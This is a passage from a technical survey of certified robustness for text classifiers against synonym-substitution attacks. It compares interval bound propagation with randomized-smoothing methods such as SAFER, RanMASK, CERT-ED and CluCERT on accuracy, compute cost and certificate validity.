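SAFER and RanMASK both have results on AG News, but their guarantees cannot be ranked. Suppose six words in the Sports-class sentence "The striker scored twice as the visitors won the cup final" have listed synonyms: "forward" for "striker", "netted" for "scored", "guests" for "visitors", "took" for "won", "trophy" for "cup" and "decider" for "final".

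Suppose a classifier returns Sports if the text contains at least one of the six original words, and Business otherwise. A certificate for five arbitrary replacements would be valid, because at least one of the six words would remain. But the attacker can replace all six with synonyms to get "The forward netted twice as the guests took the trophy decider", which the classifier labels Business.

A second classifier returns Sports if the text contains "striker" or its synonym "forward". Its answer stays the same under every combination of listed synonyms, so an all-words certificate would be valid. However, a single arbitrary replacement, such as "striker" with "bank", can change its answer.

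The choice between the two guarantees depends on whether the likely attacker will make many subtle changes or a few drastic ones. The number of variants each one covers does not settle which is stronger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, exactly five arbitrary replacements give more than 10^26 variants of this sentence, while the six synonym pairs give only 64. But the larger set does not include the sentence with all six synonyms substituted.

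### Entailment

Jia and colleagues certified two networks on all 9,824 premise-hypothesis pairs in the SNLI test set, against an all-words attack on the hypothesis only. The bag-of-words network adds up the word vectors of each sentence and classifies the pair of sums. The decomposable attention network first uses attention to relate the words of each sentence to those of the other.

Each cell gives certified accuracy first and accuracy under the genetic attack second.

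| Training | Bag of words | Decomposable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3% / 40.5% | 1.4% / 40.3% |
| Data augmentation | 7.7% / 68.5% | 1.4% / 70.8% |
| Certified training with IBP | 72.7% / 75.0% | 72.4% / 73.7% |

Certified training lowered the bag-of-words network's clean accuracy from 83% to 79%. The attention network's certified accuracy is only 1.3 points below its accuracy under attack, which shows that IBP can handle attention in a shallow model trained for certification. However, attention gave the model no advantage over the bag-of-words network.

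Data augmentation did far better here than on IMDB, where the best network's accuracy under attack was 35.2%. Jia and colleagues added four random variants of each training example. Four may be a substantial share of the variants of a nine-word hypothesis, but it is a negligible share of the 10^31 variants of a typical review.

The low certified accuracies of the augmented networks are probably poor measures of their robustness. The genetic attack kept 60 altered texts and ran for 40 rounds, which should be enough to try nearly every variant of a typical hypothesis. If so, the attention network's robust accuracy after augmentation is close to 70.8%, and IBP fails to certify it because the bounds are loose. An exhaustive check could determine robustness for most pairs without either family of certificates, but hypotheses with many replaceable words would still need a certificate.

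#### Synonyms that change the answer

Near-synonyms are riskier in entailment than in sentiment analysis because small differences in meaning can decide the label. The premise "A boy is holding a drink" entails the hypothesis "A boy has a beverage". If an attacker replaces "beverage" with "soda", the entailment fails, since the drink could be milk. The same replacement in a film review would hardly affect its sentiment.

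In this example, a replacement with a narrower meaning changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, while a broader word such as "something" would preserve entailment. Jia and colleagues' substitution sets are based on similarity and do not record which of two words is broader. If the set for "beverage" included "soda", a certificate would guarantee that the network still predicts entailment for the altered pair, even though the correct label would be neutral. A perfect classifier would change its prediction and so receive no certificate.

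The human check of the original attack does not remove this concern, because the volunteers labelled altered film reviews. Some of the 72.7% may therefore come from examples where a substitution changes the correct label but the network's prediction stays the same. How often this happens depends on how many of the listed substitutes change the correct label, which the accuracy figures do not measure.

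#### No comparable smoothing result

The published evaluations of SAFER, CISS, RanMASK, Text-CRS and CERT-ED discussed here include no certified accuracy on SNLI or on MNLI, an entailment dataset that draws on several genres of text, so there is no fair comparison between the two families on this task.

Zeng and colleagues ran RanMASK on SNLI with RoBERTa but report only accuracy under attack. Its accuracy was 21.5% under TextFooler, 5.8% under BERT-Attack and 23.0% under DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The undefended model scored between 0.6% and 4.2%. These attacks choose from larger or different sets of replacements than Jia and colleagues' attack, so the low scores do not show that RanMASK is less robust than the IBP networks.

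RanMASK masked 15% of the words in this test, too few for vote shares to certify even one arbitrary replacement. A higher masking rate would make certificates possible but leave little of the hypothesis visible. With two of nine words visible, certifying one replacement requires more than 72.2% of the votes, and certifying two requires more than 91.7%.

SAFER's certificate would suit the task better. If all nine words of a hypothesis could be replaced and each had an overlap of 0.95, the correct class would need a lead of more than 0.74, ignoring sampling error. Such a lead is hard to reach but possible, and hypotheses with fewer replaceable words would need a smaller one.

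Smoothing could also benefit more from a pre-trained model on entailment than on reviews. Zeng and colleagues' undefended RoBERTa classified 91% of unaltered SNLI pairs correctly, eight points more than Jia and colleagues' ordinary bag-of-words network. On IMDB, BERT's advantage over a CNN was about two points. A smoothed RoBERTa could therefore lose several points of clean accuracy and still outperform the certified IBP networks on unaltered pairs, but its certified accuracy would depend on how strongly the votes favor one label when the hypothesis changes at random.

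## What training, prediction and certification cost

A developer trains the model once, runs prediction on every text the system receives, and runs certification only on texts that need a certificate. IBP slows training but doesn't slow prediction, and a certificate takes almost no extra computation. Smoothing needs less extra training, but every prediction takes many forward passes and every certificate usually takes thousands.

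### Training

Across the networks that Jia and colleagues trained, one epoch (one run through the training data) took two to four times as long with IBP as with ordinary training. This is roughly what the number of matrix multiplications would suggest. An affine layer needs one in ordinary training and three in certified training, which adds one for the centre of the interval and one for its radius.

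The slowdown can be larger for recurrent networks. Bouri and Saoud timed IBP training on IMDB using one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). An epoch took 5 seconds for a CNN and 4 minutes 53 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM. They give no times for ordinary training, but an epoch of their own method, whose loss includes the ordinary loss, took 2 seconds for the CNN and 25 seconds for the LSTM. If the settings were otherwise the same, an ordinary epoch took no longer than that, so IBP slowed the CNN by a factor of at least 2.5 and the LSTM by a factor of at least 11.7. The LSTM may have slowed more because it processes words one after another, and because standard libraries contain highly optimised code for ordinary LSTMs but not for intervals.

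IBP has also needed more epochs. Ye and colleagues trained their IBP networks for 60 epochs on IMDB and 100 on Amazon reviews, compared with 10 and 20 for SAFER. A SAFER epoch takes about as long as an ordinary one, because SAFER replaces each training text with one altered copy. An IBP epoch takes two to four times as long, so 60 of them take as long as 120 to 240 ordinary epochs, or 12 to 24 times as long as SAFER's 10 epochs on IMDB. The difference hardly matters for a small CNN, since 60 epochs at 5 seconds each take five minutes.

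Smoothing a pre-trained transformer takes longer in absolute terms. Training only BERT's top layer, as Ye and colleagues did, avoids computing gradients for the layers below, but each altered text still needs a new forward pass through those layers, so the system cannot compute their outputs once and reuse them.

*CERT-ED* reports times for fine-tuning RoBERTa on one A100, with both smoothing methods altering 90% of the words. The last column is the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs.

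| Dataset | Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 258 | 30 | 2.2 |
| IMDB | RanMASK | 341 | 60 | 5.7 |
| IMDB | CERT-ED | 128 | 65 | 2.3 |
| AG News | Ordinary | 517 | 65 | 9.3 |
| AG News | RanMASK | 476 | 105 | 13.9 |
| AG News | CERT-ED | 231 | 100 | 6.4 |

Training stopped when the validation loss had not improved for 25 epochs, and the smoothed models needed more epochs to reach that point. CERT-ED's faster epochs made up for this, because its copies contain only a tenth of the words. RanMASK masks words instead of deleting them, which keeps every copy at full length, and its total training time was 1.5 to 2.6 times that of ordinary training.

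### Prediction

A network trained with IBP classifies a text in one forward pass, like an ordinary network. A smoothed classifier has to take a vote over many randomly perturbed copies of the text, even when no certificate is needed, because the guarantee does not apply to the base classifier alone.

The number of votes is adjustable, and *CERT-ED* uses 1,000 copies for an ordinary prediction and 100 when an attack is querying the model. It measured a speed of about 2.7 milliseconds per copy for RanMASK on IMDB. At that speed, a service that classified a million reviews a day would need about 31 GPUs with 1,000 copies per review and about three with 100. With one pass per review, a single GPU would finish in 45 minutes. If the system abstains on close votes, using fewer votes also makes it abstain more often.

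Slow prediction also affects measurements of attack accuracy. *CERT-ED* reports each attack's average time per IMDB review, with 100 copies per query for the smoothed models.

| Attack | Ordinary RoBERTa | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 12 s | 302 s | 173 s |
| BERT-Attack | 34 s | 333 s | 234 s |
| DeepWordBug | 7 s | 155 s | 62 s |

The tests stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. Most runs of two of the attacks, Clare and BAE-I, reached this limit against RanMASK, which partly explains why RanMASK sometimes had a higher accuracy under attack than CERT-ED. An attacker with more time might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is looser for slower models.

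### Certification

Jia and colleagues ran IBP certification for their CNN on 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds, or 5 milliseconds per review. The genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews. Computing the IBP bounds takes about as much arithmetic as two ordinary forward passes, one for the interval centres and one for the radii.

Deterministic verifiers for transformers have not matched this speed, because they need tighter bounds than IBP provides. For example, the faster of Liu and colleagues' two methods took about 13 seconds per sentence on a six-layer model.

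#### An estimate for BERT

The computation needed for a smoothing certificate for BERT depends on the size of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers of width 768. Each layer has about 12 × 768², or 7.1 million, weights in its attention and feed-forward parts, so the 12 layers have about 85 million. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a text of 256 tokens needs about 4.4 × 10^10 operations. Computing the attention scores and weighted averages adds 0.24 × 10^10, for a total of about 4.6 × 10^10.

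With 5,000 copies, a certificate takes 2.3 × 10^14 operations. A GPU that sustained 10^14 operations per second would finish in 2.3 seconds. This estimate assumes large batches and low numerical precision, and excludes the time needed to generate and tokenize the copies.

Measured times are longer. *CERT-ED* also used 5,000 copies per text in total, with a RoBERTa model whose layers are the same size as BERT's. Spam-assassin is a set of emails, and LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news.

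| Dataset | Average words | RanMASK, seconds per text | CERT-ED, seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 13.9 | 3.3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| LUN | 270 | 14.6 | 4.8 |
| SatNews | 385 | 17.8 | 5.8 |

RanMASK's 13.3 seconds on IMDB is almost six times the estimate. Part of the difference seems to be a fixed time per text. The times for AG News, IMDB and Spam-assassin are all within 4% of a formula that adds about 2.1 seconds per text to 0.05 seconds for each word left in a copy, counting masks as words. The 2.1 seconds would cover work that does not depend on the length of the copies, such as generating them and starting each batch. On LUN and SatNews, CERT-ED took about 40% longer than the formula predicts.

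The fixed processing time, which does not depend on copy length, also explains why shorter copies save less time than expected. CERT-ED deletes 90% of the words, but it is only four times as fast as RanMASK on IMDB and 1.7 times as fast on AG News. On AG News, where only about four words remain in each copy, nearly all of CERT-ED's processing time would be fixed.

The next table shows how the cost grows with the number of forward passes. It applies the 256-token estimate and RanMASK's measured speed on IMDB to the sample sizes that different methods use.

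| Forward passes | Where this number occurs | Estimated time | Time at RanMASK's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary prediction | 0.0005 s | 0.003 s |
| 100 | CERT-ED prediction under attack | 0.05 s | 0.27 s |
| 1,000 | CERT-ED prediction | 0.46 s | 2.7 s |
| 5,000 | SAFER certificate | 2.3 s | 13 s |
| 30,050 | CISS certificate | 14 s | 80 s |
| 100,100 | Text-CRS certificate | 46 s | 4.5 minutes |

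CISS runs its small encoder only once per text, but BERT still has to process the noisy copies, which takes nearly all the computation. The last row may explain why Zhang and colleagues tested Text-CRS on only 500 texts from each dataset. At RanMASK's speed, 500 reviews would take 37 hours.

At the measured speeds, certifying all 25,000 IMDB test reviews takes about 93 GPU-hours with RanMASK and 23 with CERT-ED. IBP on a CNN would take about two minutes at Jia and colleagues' speed. These times are only roughly comparable because the models and probably the hardware differ, but most of the gap comes from the randomized methods' 5,000 forward passes per review.

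Certifying a test set with smoothing can take more computation than training the model. SAFER's ten epochs on the 25,000 IMDB training reviews take about 250,000 forward passes, while certifying 1,250 test reviews takes 6.25 million. RanMASK needed 5.7 hours to train on IMDB and 16 times as long to certify the test set. A developer can estimate certified accuracy from a sample, and 1,000 reviews would take RanMASK less than four hours. A system that has to certify every text it receives must run the full procedure each time.

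### Cutting the number of passes

The altered copies don't depend on one another, so a GPU can classify many of them in one batch, and several GPUs can share the work. This shortens the wait for a certificate but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The other ways of saving time reduce the number of copies or the work per copy.

#### Shorter copies

Deleting the mask symbols from a masked copy before classifying it reduces computation without weakening the guarantee, because RanMASK's certificate with β = 1 holds for any base classifier. With 26 of 256 tokens left, a BERT pass needs about a tenth of the operations. However, the base classifier has to be trained on such shortened texts and loses the positions of the visible words, so the votes may be less decisive, particularly for short texts.

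#### Stopping early

Many texts do not need the full sample, since a text may already qualify for a certificate if the first few hundred votes are nearly unanimous. But checking an ordinary confidence bound after every batch raises the risk of a false certificate, as does repeating the whole test. With four checks at an error probability of 1% each, the total risk could be as high as 4%.

One solution is to divide the error probability among the checks. Suppose a procedure checks the votes after 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 copies and allows an error probability of 0.25% at each check, for a total of at most 1%. A 40-word text with four visible words needs a vote share of 92.7% to be certified against five changed words. If the first 100 votes all agree, the lower bound on the vote share is 94.2%, and the procedure can issue the certificate after 100 of the 5,000 copies. If two of the 100 differ,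 the bound is 90.3% and the procedure continues.

Dividing the error lowers the bound only slightly, from 99.91% to 99.88% after 5,000 unanimous votes. Giving up early on a text is even simpler, because withholding a certificate can never create a false one. If only 60% of the first 500 votes are for the leading class, there is little point in classifying another 4,500 copies to see whether its share exceeds 92.7%.

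#### Reusing votes

RanMASK can use a single set of votes to test whether a text withstands one changed word, two changed words and so on. It draws the copies in the same way whatever the number of changes, so every test can use the same lower bound on the vote share. If that bound is correct, all the results are correct, so testing more numbers of changes does not increase the error probability. The same applies to SAFER with different limits on the number of replaced words.

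For very short texts, classifying every possible masked copy can take less compute than sampling. A nine-word hypothesis with two visible words has only 36 masked copies, so an exact certificate takes 36 forward passes instead of thousands. A 20-word sentence has 190 copies with two visible words and 4,845 with four. With four, computing the exact vote share takes slightly fewer passes than a sample of 5,000. With five, there are 15,504 copies, and sampling takes fewer passes.

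#### Choosing a smaller sample

Zhang and colleagues found that sampling more copies in Text-CRS's certificate against inserted words gave higher certified accuracy and larger certificates, especially on IMDB. The more likely explanation for the larger effect on IMDB is that more of its reviews had vote shares close to a threshold, where a tighter confidence bound makes a difference. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to longer texts having more possible altered copies, which would require a larger sample. But the bound depends only on the vote counts and the error probability, so a sample of 1,000 is equally informative whether there are a million possible copies or 10^30.

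Sample size also matters when comparing the speed of smoothing methods. WordDP, which bases its certificates on differential privacy, is presented as faster than SAFER. With the same base classifier, nearly all the time goes into forward passes, so differences in speed come mostly from the number of copies. SAFER would run about 50 times as fast with 100 copies as with 5,000, but many texts would lose their certificates because the margin for sampling error would be larger. A speed-up over SAFER is therefore informative only if both methods have the same error probability and certify a similar share of texts against the same attack.

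### Large language models as base classifiers

A large language model can act as a base classifier without further training, since it can be prompted to label each altered copy, but this takes much more computation than using BERT. A model with seven billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10^10 operations per token. If the instructions and a short text together take up 100 tokens, one classification needs 1.4 × 10^12 operations, about 30 times as many as BERT needs for 256 tokens. Classifying a thousand copies would take 14 seconds at 10^14 operations per second.

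A model that has not been trained on masked text may also classify it poorly. SelfDenoise (Ji et al., 2024) has the language model fill in the masked words before classifying the result. This adds a second query for every masked copy, which is slower because the model generates the completed text one token at a time.

#### CluCERT's method and results

In *CluCERT*, Wang and colleagues replace this step with one that takes less computation. The language model first ranks the words by importance, and the method keeps only a fixed number of them. It then masks random words in the shortened text and replaces them with similar words from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, and from lists of words with nearby vectors. It groups the altered copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The language model classifies these copies, and the votes determine the certificate.

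Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 2,000 texts per dataset, with 1,000 copies per text and an error probability of 5%. Classifying every copy would take two million queries per dataset. The table gives the average number of changed words reported as certified for each method, all on shortened texts. GSM8K is a set of math word problems for schoolchildren.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
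| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Certified accuracy appears in a plot without listed values, and it cannot be worked out from the average number of word changes a text withstands. An average of 1.5 could mean that half the texts withstand three changes and the rest none, or that half withstand one and half withstand two.

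CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise when both produced 1,000 copies of a single input. It is faster mainly because it looks up replacement words instead of getting them from a language model. It still needs queries to classify the copies and rank the words.

#### Whether the guarantees hold

CluCERT's certificates do not appear to be valid for the original texts. One reason is that they apply to the shortened text, while an attacker changes the full one. Changing a single word could alter the ranking, so the method would keep different words and the shortened versions of the original and changed texts would differ in many places.

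CluCERT's faster replacement step may also make its certificate invalid. A masking certificate is valid only if the hidden words have no influence on the copy. SelfDenoise meets this condition because its language model receives only the visible words when it fills the gaps. CluCERT, however, appears to choose replacements that resemble the hidden word. If an attacker has changed "thoughtful" to "polite", CluCERT would then look up words similar to "polite", and the changed word would influence the copy even though it was masked.

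Discarding copies also distorts the vote. Suppose 700 of 1,000 copies are classified as positive, and the largest group contains 650 of the positive copies and 50 negative ones. The positive share rises from 70% to 93%, although the classifier's answers have not changed. The proof limits how far an attack can shift the vote among all the copies, but not within the largest group, which may be a different group after the attack. Wang and colleagues prove that the certificate grows if grouping raises the correct class's share, but this does not make it safe to compute the certificate from the filtered share.

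CluCERT's formula contains a factor γ that plays the same role as RanMASK's β. Wang and colleagues also set γ to the correct class's vote share, which is unsafe for the same reason.

SelfDenoise's slower step, in which a language model fills in the masked words, can be part of a valid certificate. That model and the one that classifies the result together form a base classifier, so the masking certificate with β = 1 applies to them. Poor replacements, which Wang and colleagues criticise in SelfDenoise, can lower the vote share without invalidating the guarantee. Each copy needs at least two queries, so a text with 1,000 copies needs at least 2,000.
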